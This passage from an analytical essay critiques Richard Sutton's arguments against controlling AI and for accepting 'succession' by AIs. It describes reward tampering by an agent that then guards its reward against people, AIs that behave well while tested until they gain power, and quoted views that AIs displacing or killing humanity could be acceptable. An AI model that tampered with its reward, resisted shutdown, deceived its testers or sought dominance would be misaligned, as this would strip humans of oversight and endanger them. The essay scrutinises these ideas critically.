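If one side wins 95% of the time, it expects 8.5 from fighting, and the other side expects to lose 0.5. Cooperation still makes sense, since it gives them 14 in total, compared with 8 after a fight. But the stronger side will cooperate only for more than 8.5, which leaves the weaker side less than 5.5. The weaker side may get far less, because it would rather accept nothing than fight.

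So Sutton is right that great inequality doesn't by itself make war rational. But how much the weaker side gets from peace depends heavily on the 4 extra units that cooperation brings. If the stronger side learns to do all the work itself, the total falls back to 10 and the weaker side gets less than 1.5. If the stronger side also no longer loses anything by fighting, the weaker side gets less than 0.5. AI that is much more capable than people could plausibly bring about both changes.

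The example leaves out sympathy and law, which both matter. Most weak people are safe from strong ones because courts and police protect them. In his slides, Sutton calls for "mechanisms (social, legal, political, cultural)" to make coexistence between AIs and people go well, and such mechanisms might hold if AIs had their own reasons to uphold them. But an institution that people run can restrain only those who are weaker than it is or who accept its authority. Sutton also writes in the slides that AIs will differ from other people in having "greater diversity and asymmetries" and that conventional humans will inevitably be less important. He recommended that people lose their sense of entitlement and include AIs in their circle of empathy, but neither step gives an AI a reason to include people in its own circle.

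Ten years later he gave a fuller picture of the world he wants. BTA's *2024 Turing Award Winner Sutton* (2025) reports his remarks at a forum in Heidelberg, where he said that the alternative to control is that "there are no dominant forces". He compared this to relations among nations, none of which dominates all the others, and to coral reefs and jungles, where many forces compete. He argued that dystopia follows whenever one entity gains dominant control.

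If that last claim is true, people have good reason to fear an AI that becomes far stronger than everything else, or a company or government that owns one. Sutton's picture is reassuring only if many AIs of similar strength restrain each other and people are safe among them. The first condition doesn't guarantee the second. A reef can stay in balance for thousands of years while most of the animals born there get eaten, and European powers largely stayed at peace with one another in the late 19th century while they divided up most of Africa.

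Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a Google vice-president who shared the Toronto stage with Sutton, questioned thinking about intelligence in terms of dominance. He said that people who imagine smarter beings exterminating less smart ones forget that there are "virtually zero instances of that in the historical record". Sutton agreed and said that his thinking aims to develop approaches that avoid dominance.

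This may be nearly right as a claim about deliberate extermination. People rarely set out to destroy a species, but they have destroyed many, usually while pursuing something else. Hunters seeking meat and fat wiped out Steller's sea cow within about 30 years of its discovery in 1741. The usual fear about AI is similarly that it will want something incompatible with human survival, even if it doesn't hate people. Most of Sutton's opponents share his aim of avoiding dominance, but stating that aim does not explain how to achieve it.

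### An agent that seizes its own reward

Another objection comes from within reinforcement learning. In *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (2022), Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne describe an agent that becomes dangerous by being good at getting reward, even though it resents no one and nobody has enslaved it. Hutter was a DeepMind researcher.

They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how well the world is going. A camera reads the number and passes it to the agent as its reward. The agent's experience so far fits two hypotheses equally well: the reward is the number on the box, or the reward is whatever number the camera sees. A capable agent has reason to find out which is true, and can do so easily by holding a piece of paper with a 1 on it in front of the camera. If the reward goes up to 1, the agent has learned that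 it can get the maximum reward permanently without improving the world.

After that, anyone who might take the paper away is a threat. For an agent that can secure a reward of 1 at every step, with the discount γ set at 0.99, an endless run of rewards is worth 100. If people have one chance in a thousand at each step of stopping the agent permanently, the run is worth only about 91. A plan that removes this risk is therefore worth up to nine immediate rewards. Since some small risk always remains, the agent can always use more energy and materials to guard against it, which brings it into conflict with people who need them too.

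The three researchers conclude that a sufficiently advanced agent would probably behave like this, with catastrophic results, if several assumptions hold. The agent has to form hypotheses at least as well as a person does, plan rationally, and have no strong built-in bias towards the hypothesis its designers intended. It also has to lose little by experimenting and be able to outmanoeuvre people who try to stop it. One can doubt each of these assumptions, but an AI researcher who thinks that intelligence is skill at getting reward, as Sutton more or less does, can't easily dismiss the argument.

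In the closing chapter of their textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (second edition, 2018), Sutton and Barto warn that agents can discover unexpected ways to make their environments deliver reward, and that some of these may be dangerous. They compare this to old stories in which someone gets exactly what they wished for and regrets it. Engineers have long had to manage similar hazards in control systems, they write, and extending those engineers' methods to make agents acceptably safe in the physical world is a pressing task.

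Silver and Sutton returned to safety in their essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They acknowledge that agents acting on their own for long periods will give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that learning from experience will increase some risks. But they think developers can correct a badly chosen reward as they go along. For instance, if an agent is maximizing paperclip production, signs of human concern could lead to a change in its reward before it has used up the Earth's resources. They add that this doesn't guarantee perfect alignment.

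The proposal is sensible for agents that can't foresee the correction or can't prevent it. An agent of the kind Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe could foresee and prevent it, which would give the agent a reason to keep people looking content while it carried on. Sutton's support for the proposal is also surprising, because adjusting an AI's reward whenever people dislike what it is doing is a way of controlling its goals, which is fairly close to what he questioned in Toronto.

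Another possible reply is that agents trained on reward don't necessarily end up caring about it. In the discussion of *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment*, a critique of Silver and Sutton's essay, one commenter suggests that reinforcement learning may instead give an agent a collection of "pulls and aversions" that it doesn't fully understand and that needn't form a coherent plan. Human values look a lot like this. Most people know that some drugs would bring them intense pleasure, but they don't organise their lives around getting them. The commenter was unsure whether a much smarter AI would stay that way, and it seems nobody else knows either. Sutton can't rely much on this reply anyway, because the agent in the Alberta Plan learns a model of its world and uses it to plan for more reward, and a good enough model would include the people who provide the reward.

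### Centralized control and who gains from fear

Sutton thinks that trying to control AI would be a mistake for political reasons, even if AI really is dangerous. At Amii's conference in May 2025, he cited calls to pause AI development, impose safety requirements and restrict computing power as examples of centralized control. Hemmadi (2025) reports in *Sutton warns of risk of ‘centralized control of AI’* that Sutton likened these measures to the ways governments try to control populations, such as speech restrictions and tariffs. Sutton writes in *The future of AI*, an abstract for a talk at a mathematics institute in Los Angeles, that "the politics of AI parallels the politics of people". In both cases, he writes, people should avoid centralized control based on fear and seek decentralized cooperation, in which many parties with their own goals work together without one authority over them.

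Sutton told the Singapore audience he was afraid that central authorities might take too much power and become authoritarian, or might just burden everyone with "sclerotic friction". In Heidelberg he said that if people insisted on someone being in control, it would be some government, perhaps Donald Trump. He describes his views as libertarian.

People who fear AI should take this part of Sutton's case most seriously. A worldwide cap on computing power would need inspectors with access to data centres everywhere, and whoever controlled the inspectors could abuse that power. Sutton's comparison with speech is weaker, because restrictions on speech limit what everyone may say, whereas a computing cap would bind mainly the few organisations able to train the largest systems. Governments also restrict nuclear material and untested drugs, and few people regard that as a way of controlling the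 population. Whether AI should be treated like speech or like nuclear material depends on how dangerous it is, which the comparison can't settle.

Sutton also groups very different measures under one label. A safety requirement can be as modest as the rules for self-driving cars, which he accepts are tools. A pause need not come from a central authority. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called for AI companies and countries to cooperate in pacing the development of the most advanced systems, with more outside observers. If separate parties agree to slow down because each thinks it is better off doing so, that looks like the decentralized cooperation Sutton favours.

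His objection to regulation also has a timing problem. He said in Heidelberg that it was "far too early" to regulate AI, because the field is new and most of what people call AI is mere computation, not real intelligence. But he gives a one in four chance of human-like intelligence by 2030. Laws and treaties commonly take years to agree, so by his own estimate there was a fair chance in 2025 that waiting for real intelligence would leave too little time to regulate it.

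Sutton offers openness as an alternative to control. Openmind gives its research away so that no country can dominate it, and he told Jin and other reporters in July 2026 that making advanced knowledge more transparent lowers the risk of misuse. Oak Lab, however, will protect some of its technology with patents for a time. Openness does work against monopoly, but how it would prevent misuse is less clear, since it also gives the knowledge to people with bad intentions.

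Sutton does have his own worries. He told BetaKit that people should be afraid of believing whatever ChatGPT tells them, though he blamed this on gullibility, not the technology. He won't work on military AI and said researchers shouldn't be eager to build systems that project force. He most fears that AI will become a scapegoat for the world's problems, and he is disappointed in colleagues who he thinks are helping to demonize their own field.

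He went further at a conference in Shanghai in September 2025, where he called the fear of AI "exaggerated", according to the Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025). He said that some groups and individuals stir up this fear and gain from it. The Logic's *Doom, Inc* gives some evidence for this. It describes a well-funded global movement to warn people about AI, and begins with an email in which the president of the Future of Life Institute, which hosted Sutton in 2015, invites a retired researcher in Mexico to "join Hinton, Bengio & Amodei". Organisations like that need donors, who respond to alarm. An AI company may also gain when people believe its product is powerful enough to be dangerous.

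But some of the people who warn about AI have given up jobs at leading AI companies, and it is hard to see how that counts as benefiting from fear. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI before Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Franzen (2026), in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all*, reports this and adds that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, then gave a chance of more than 10% that AI would cause human extinction within a decade. Franzen doesn't share the fear and worries more about people using AI to oppress each other. AFP (2026) reported that workers at several major companies had resigned with similar warnings, and quoted Bengio as saying "We're losing control".

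People also profit when the public is calm about AI. Aidan Gomez, who has called existential fear a distraction, is chief executive of Cohere, which sells AI products. Sutton was raising money for Oak Lab in the summer of 2026. These interests don't make either of them wrong, just as a charity's need for donations doesn't make its warnings false.

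## Sutton's argument for accepting succession by AI

Sutton uses "succession" to mean that the leading role in the world passes from ordinary humans to AIs, or to humans whom technology has made more intelligent. This could happen without extinction, since people might live on comfortably while AIs made the important decisions. It could also happen slowly. *Divide-and-Conquer Dynamics in AI-Driven Disempowerment* (Park and Tegmark, 2023) describes how AI could take over one occupation after another until people have no economic use, and then lose their political bargaining power as well. But this would not be succession if the power went to the few humans who own the AIs.

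Sutton's prediction is easier to fulfil if enhanced humans count as successors. If people used brain implants to keep up with AI and stayed in charge, that would qualify, and many of his opponents would be delighted. But he seems to see enhancement as a step towards succession by AI. Turing Post quotes him as saying that our successors would be enhanced humans "and then AIs", and that this "need not be viewed as bad in any way".

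### The Shanghai talk

Sutton gave a talk titled "AI Succession" in Shanghai in July 2023. In the passages Park and Tegmark quote, he called succession inevitable and said that AI would eventually become "more important in almost all ways than ordinary humans". He said people should not resist this, but "should embrace it and prepare for it." He asked why anyone would want more intelligent beings "kept subservient to us".

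In the same quotation, Sutton also says that AIs would displace people from existence, and that people should "bow out when we can no longer contribute". He was reading these words aloud from *Robot*, a late-1990s book by the roboticist Hans Moravec. His choice to quote them tells us something about his view, but quoting Moravec is not quite the same as saying in his own voice that people should go out of existence.

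Sutton draws a good deal on Moravec's work. In *Mind Children* (1988), Moravec imagined the human race "usurped by its own artificial progeny". In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1995), he estimated that emulating a whole brain would take about a million personal computers. Machines were getting a thousand times faster every 20 years, so one personal computer should be enough after about 40 years. Sutton's 2015 slides reproduce a chart of Moravec's that extrapolates in the same way.

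### The four premises

Sutton set out his reasoning most clearly in September 2025, in an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Richard Sutton – Father of RL thinks LLMs are a dead end*. It has four parts:

1. No government or organization gives humanity a single dominant point of view, and people do not agree on how the world should be run.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
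3. They will not stop at human level, and will reach superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than people).
4. Over time, the most intelligent things around will gain resources and power.

Sutton said the four premises together make succession "sort of inevitable". Patel accepted all four. But in the 2015 slides, Sutton had put the chance that human-level AI would ever arrive at about 90%. If each premise were 90% likely and independent of the others, the chance that all four are true would be 0.9⁴, or about 66%. That is high, but it would leave about a one in three chance of some other future, which would be well worth planning for.

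Humanity's present lack of unity would make succession inevitable only if it lasted and people couldn't coordinate without unity. In 1987, countries that agreed on very little else began phasing out the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, without a world government. Coordinating on AI is harder because the rewards for cheating are much larger, but the lack of unity shows only that coordination is difficult. Sutton also isn't a neutral observer, since he campaigns against pauses and computing caps, which are some of the ways people might coordinate.

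Park and Tegmark's paper shows how a belief in inevitability can help to make itself true. In their model, people who want to keep AI from replacing humans must decide whether to unite, and each of them joins only if

increase in the chance of winning × benefit of winning > cost of joining

Suppose winning is worth 100 to someone, the drawbacks of joining amount to 5, and unity raises the chance of winning from 20% to 30%. The expected benefit of joining is then 10, so the person joins. Someone who thinks unity raises the chance only from zero to 0.1% expects a benefit of 0.1 and doesn't join. If enough people think this way, the movement loses.

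Park and Tegmark call this attitude defeatism and use Sutton's talk as an example. They also list him under "collaborationism", the belief that one would gain from the other side's victory. In using that label, they assume that people and AIs are on opposite sides, which Sutton disputes. The charge of defeatism is fairer, although it doesn't show that his prediction is wrong, only that it could do harm if it were.

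In support of the second premise, Sutton argued in 2015 that if people are biological machines, researchers will eventually reverse-engineer them. This is hard to dispute, given enough time. He also gave a 25% chance of human-level AI by 2030, 50% by 2040 and 10% for never. In Shanghai on 19 July 2026, he gave a 10% chance that people would understand intelligence at a deep level by 2030 and 50% by 2040, as Jin Yezi reported in *“经验时代”的ChatGPT时刻何时到来？* (2026). The two forecasts concern nearly the same event, because his 2015 slides defined human-level AI as something people create once they understand the principles of intelligence well enough.

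The passage of time can explain the drop from 25% to 10%. If the original 25 percentage points were spread evenly from 2015 to 2030, about 19 of them belonged to years that had already passed by July 2026. That leaves about 6 out of the remaining 81, or 7%, for the time up to 2030, and about 38% for the time up to 2040. Sutton's new figures are higher than both, so by this measure he has become slightly more optimistic since 2015.

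In 2025, however, Sutton was still giving the old odds for human-like intelligence. Either he cut his estimate sharply within about a year, or he now thinks that someone might build such an AI before anyone understands intelligence. The second possibility would weaken his reasons for welcoming succession, which depend on understanding intelligence.

Sutton's claim that researchers won't stop at human level seems to be the strongest of the four. Designers can use materials that evolution never had and can test changes much faster. AlphaGo already played better than any human when DeepMind built a stronger program. An AI could also copy itself, and Sutton suggested to Patel that it might send copies to learn about other subjects and report back. There is also a financial incentive. In his talk *AI: What If We Succeed?*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell estimates that human-level AI would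 be worth at least about $15 quadrillion in cash and says that the incentive gets harder to resist as the goal gets closer.

More intelligent species seem to gain power over less intelligent ones, as chimpanzees now depend on human decisions for their survival. The link between intelligence and power is much looser among people. For example, the physicists who designed the first atomic bombs didn't get to decide whether to drop them. But people differ little in intelligence compared with the gap Sutton has in mind between AI and people, so the comparison between species is probably the better guide.

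How an AI uses its intelligence also depends on its goals. Russell thinks that if the problem is posed as keeping power forever over more intelligent machines, people obviously can't do it. He therefore proposes building machines whose only aim is to further people's interests, and which are uncertain what those interests are. Such a machine has a reason to leave alone anything it has no instructions about. It also has a reason to let people switch it off, because their wanting to do so is evidence that it has misunderstood them.

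Russell admits that this research is not ready to replace current systems. But if it worked, a machine could be far more intelligent than people and still act on their behalf. Sutton's fourth premise is therefore most convincing for AIs with independent goals, and developers still have some choice about whether to build them.

### Reasons to welcome succession

Even if succession is inevitable, it does not follow that people should embrace it, just as few people embrace death because it is inevitable. Sutton recognises this. He told Patel that succession could turn out well or badly, and he offered separate reasons for thinking positively about it.

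One part of Sutton's argument is what he calls the age of design, a phrase that also appears in the title of his recorded talk *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (Amii, 2025). He divides the history of the universe into four stages, in which dust formed stars, stars made planets, planets gave rise to life, and life is now giving rise to designed things. Until now, the most interesting things on Earth have been replicators, which can copy themselves without understanding how they work. Parents, for example, make intelligent children without knowing what intelligence is. A designer who understands intelligence can change it deliberately, and designed minds will go on to design others. Sutton thinks people should be proud of starting this.

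Today's AI doesn't fit the description very well. Engineers can copy a large neural network in minutes but understand little of how it works inside, so in Sutton's terms it is closer to a replicator than to a design. His own approach has the same problem, because the 2015 slides recommend "meta-design", where people design only general principles and leave the rest to computation and data. Russell parodies this sort of engineering by imagining an aviation industry that breeds larger and larger birds until they can carry passengers, but in tests the birds eat the passengers or drop them in the ocean.

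Sutton can answer that a learning method is a design even if nobody designs what the AI learns. But then people might understand how their successors learn without knowing what those successors want. Sutton has a similar worry on the AIs' behalf, and told Patel that an AI absorbing knowledge from its copies could take in viruses or "hidden goals" that might change it or take it over. If a superintelligent mind can end up with goals it never chose, a human developer can presumably also give it goals by accident.

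Sutton also said that people can choose whether to be proud of AIs as offspring or horrified because "they're not us". Patel replied that people would have good reason not to want to hand over power even to other humans if they expected the next generation to be Nazis. Sutton responded that most people already have little influence over who controls atomic bombs or governments. He added that people's attitudes to change depend on how good they think things are now, and that he thinks they are "pretty bad".

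This argument has some merit, because a person with no say in how the world is run has less to lose from a change of rulers. But present rulers need ordinary people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and superintelligent rulers might not. A bad situation also doesn't justify every change. Patel pointed out that a Russian in the 1900s could have agreed that the tsar was governing badly and still wanted to know what kind of change was on offer, such as the Bolshevik Revolution, before supporting it.

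Sutton accepted that people should try to make the future good, but he warned against feeling entitled to always have things go our way because "we are here first". He said it is "kind of aggressive" to insist that the whole future follow one's own wishes, because people who want different futures will end up in conflict. He thought it better to work on local goals, such as those for one's family.

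This is a reasonable criticism of anyone who wants humans to run the universe forever, but it has much less force against someone who wants her children to live to old age. Her goal is local, but she can't protect it by local means if AIs decide what happens to everyone. *Alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues that people may have goals "just because you have them" and needn't justify them in objective language. In reinforcement learning, agents don't have to justify their rewards either, so it is odd to ask humans to show that they deserve to survive.

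### Whether it can be voluntary

Patel suggested treating AIs as good parents treat children, by giving them sound values such as honesty and a refusal to do harm, without planning their lives. Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. He then added that change should be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", a condition he called very important.

Sutton's first premise is that people don't agree on how the world should be run. This lack of consensus is supposed to make succession unstoppable, but it also makes succession very unlikely to be voluntary for everyone. Something inevitable can be voluntary. John Locke imagined a man who wakes up in a locked room with a friend he has been longing to see, and who stays willingly although he couldn't leave if he tried. Succession could be voluntary in this sense if everybody happened to want it. But if people disagree,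 some of them will refuse, and if succession happens regardless, somebody will be imposing it on them.

Perhaps Sutton means only that nobody should have to accept something like a brain implant, and that people who want to live as before should be able to. That freedom would be worth having, but those people would still live in a world that others run, on terms they never agreed to.

His warnings about fear are puzzling for a related reason. If succession is certain, frightened people can't stop it, so it is unclear why their fear matters. The best reply on his behalf is that succession is certain, but how well it goes depends on what people do. Frightened people might try to enslave AIs and so turn them into enemies. This reply is consistent, but if people can make succession go worse, they can presumably also make it go better. An obvious way to try is to take care over the goals of AIs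 while there is still time, and people often take care because they are afraid.

### Successors that protect, feel nothing or kill

Sutton's attitude is easiest to share if the successors keep people safe, which is the coexistence he calls for in his slides. The main worry would then be that people could do little if the AIs changed their minds.

Hendrycks (2026), in *Eigenism*, gives one reason why they might not. Every advanced AI will eventually be obsolete, so an AI that discards weaker partners is supporting a rule under which later AIs may discard it. Other AIs would also have reason to trust it less. Hendrycks admits that concern for reputation is rarely an absolute deterrent. An AI might also expect its own successors not to care how it had treated a different species.

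Successors might also lack conscious experience, even if they were brilliant at science and engineering. Sutton doesn't seem to have said publicly whether that would be a loss. McCarthy's definition of intelligence doesn't include feelings, and although Sutton compares reward to pleasure and pain in his slides, a program can maximize a number without enjoying it. Sutton praises humanity as the most interesting part of the universe so far, but in a universe without conscious experience, nobody could find anything interesting.

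Others who welcome succession pay more attention to this. The Trajectory's interview with the cosmologist Martin Rees is subtitled "If They're Conscious, We Should Step Aside". That condition matters a great deal because, without it, a person could welcome as progress the end of everything that has ever mattered to anyone.

David Price asked Sutton whether he would be at peace with AIs deciding to wipe out humanity. According to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, which excerpts Price's essay, Sutton replied that there was nothing sacred about human DNA and that most species go extinct eventually. If people really were "holding the universe back" from being the best it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK".

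It is hard to see how the condition in that answer could be met. AIs powerful enough to kill everyone would hardly need to, since they could leave people one planet and use the rest of the universe. The remark about DNA doesn't address the usual objection, which is that killing eight billion people would be wrong because of what it did to each of them, whether or not their species was special. Sutton's answer is also hard to reconcile with his other views, since nobody would have volunteered. And if he doubts that there are universal values, it isn't clear what would make one universe the best, or who would be entitled to judge.

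Moravec tried to soften the point in a 1995 interview, archived by Elon University, by saying that robots taking over would be no more an extinction than the arrival of a new generation of children. The comparison might work if people gradually stopped having children and died of old age, but not if robots killed them, because children don't normally replace their parents by killing them.

The economist Robin Hanson, who also sees AIs as descendants, thinks they are unlikely to kill people. In Quillette's *AIs Will Be Our Mind Children* (2023), he argues that developers monitor and test AI agents often and in detail, so it would take a sudden and radical change for AIs to try to kill everyone. This is less reassuring about AIs that can tell when they are being tested, because they have a reason to behave well until they have enough power not to need to.

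### Supporters and critics

Larry Page, one of Google's founders, has taken a similar position. According to Tegmark's account, repeated by Landymore, Page called digital life "the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution at a 2015 birthday party for Elon Musk. In the abstract for his Los Angeles talk, Sutton similarly suggests that people should see AI as a stage the universe was bound to reach and meet it with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

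Daniel Faggella, an AI entrepreneur, argues that the purpose of developing advanced AI should be to create a "worthy successor", a phrase Moravec used in 1995. Faggella interviewed Sutton in August 2024 for a series of that name. The episode's title, *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place* (2024), suggests an argument that people would give up little by accepting succession. No person or government has ever controlled history, but humans have made all of its political decisions, and even the worst rulers needed air, food and other people. In Faggella's view, an AI can fail to be worthy, whereas Sutton has not said what kind of AI people would be right to refuse.

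The journalist Sigal Samuel attended one of Faggella's symposiums, at the New York Academy of Sciences in September 2025. In Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), she calls for a new humanism to oppose the "AI successionists". Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the symposium that he wanted AI to be a tool for human flourishing. According to the newsletter version of her article, Faggella replied that they were probably in the only room in the country where most people disagreed with Carson.

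Samuel also argues, on Illing's podcast episode *The people who want AI to replace us*, that the movement borrows old religious ideas of salvation and transcendence. Sutton's four stages of the universe do resemble those ideas. But an idea can resemble a religious one and still be true, so the comparison works better as a warning about why succession appeals to people than as an argument against it.

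Hendrycks has a more direct reply, aimed at utilitarianism, the view that everyone's wellbeing counts equally. If AIs are cheaper to keep happy than people, that view seems to recommend replacing people with them. Hendrycks proposes that an agent should instead judge an outcome by

S = Σ c × w

where w is how well each individual is doing and c is how much of the agent's own pattern (its memories, values and relationships) that individual carries. Individuals who share a trait also share the credit for it, so adding more copies of the same mind achieves little.

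In an invented example, a community of ten people each have a wellbeing of 10 and a connectedness of 0.1, so their total wellbeing weighted by connectedness is 10. If they are replaced by a thousand AIs that each have a wellbeing of 20 but together have only 0.05 of the community's pattern, the weighted total falls to 1. Unweighted wellbeing rises from 100 to 20,000.

Sutton might call this formula a form of entitlement. Hendrycks can answer that hardly anyone blames a parent for saving their own child from a fire before two strangers. The harder problem is that the formula also applies to AIs, and an AI with no ties to people would have no reason of this kind to keep them alive. Hendrycks agrees with Sutton that people can't rely on controlling AIs forever, and wants AIs to build long shared histories with particular people. This resembles the upbringing Sutton hopes to give robots in Beijing,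 except that Hendrycks would restrict AIs' autonomy until they had become part of human society.
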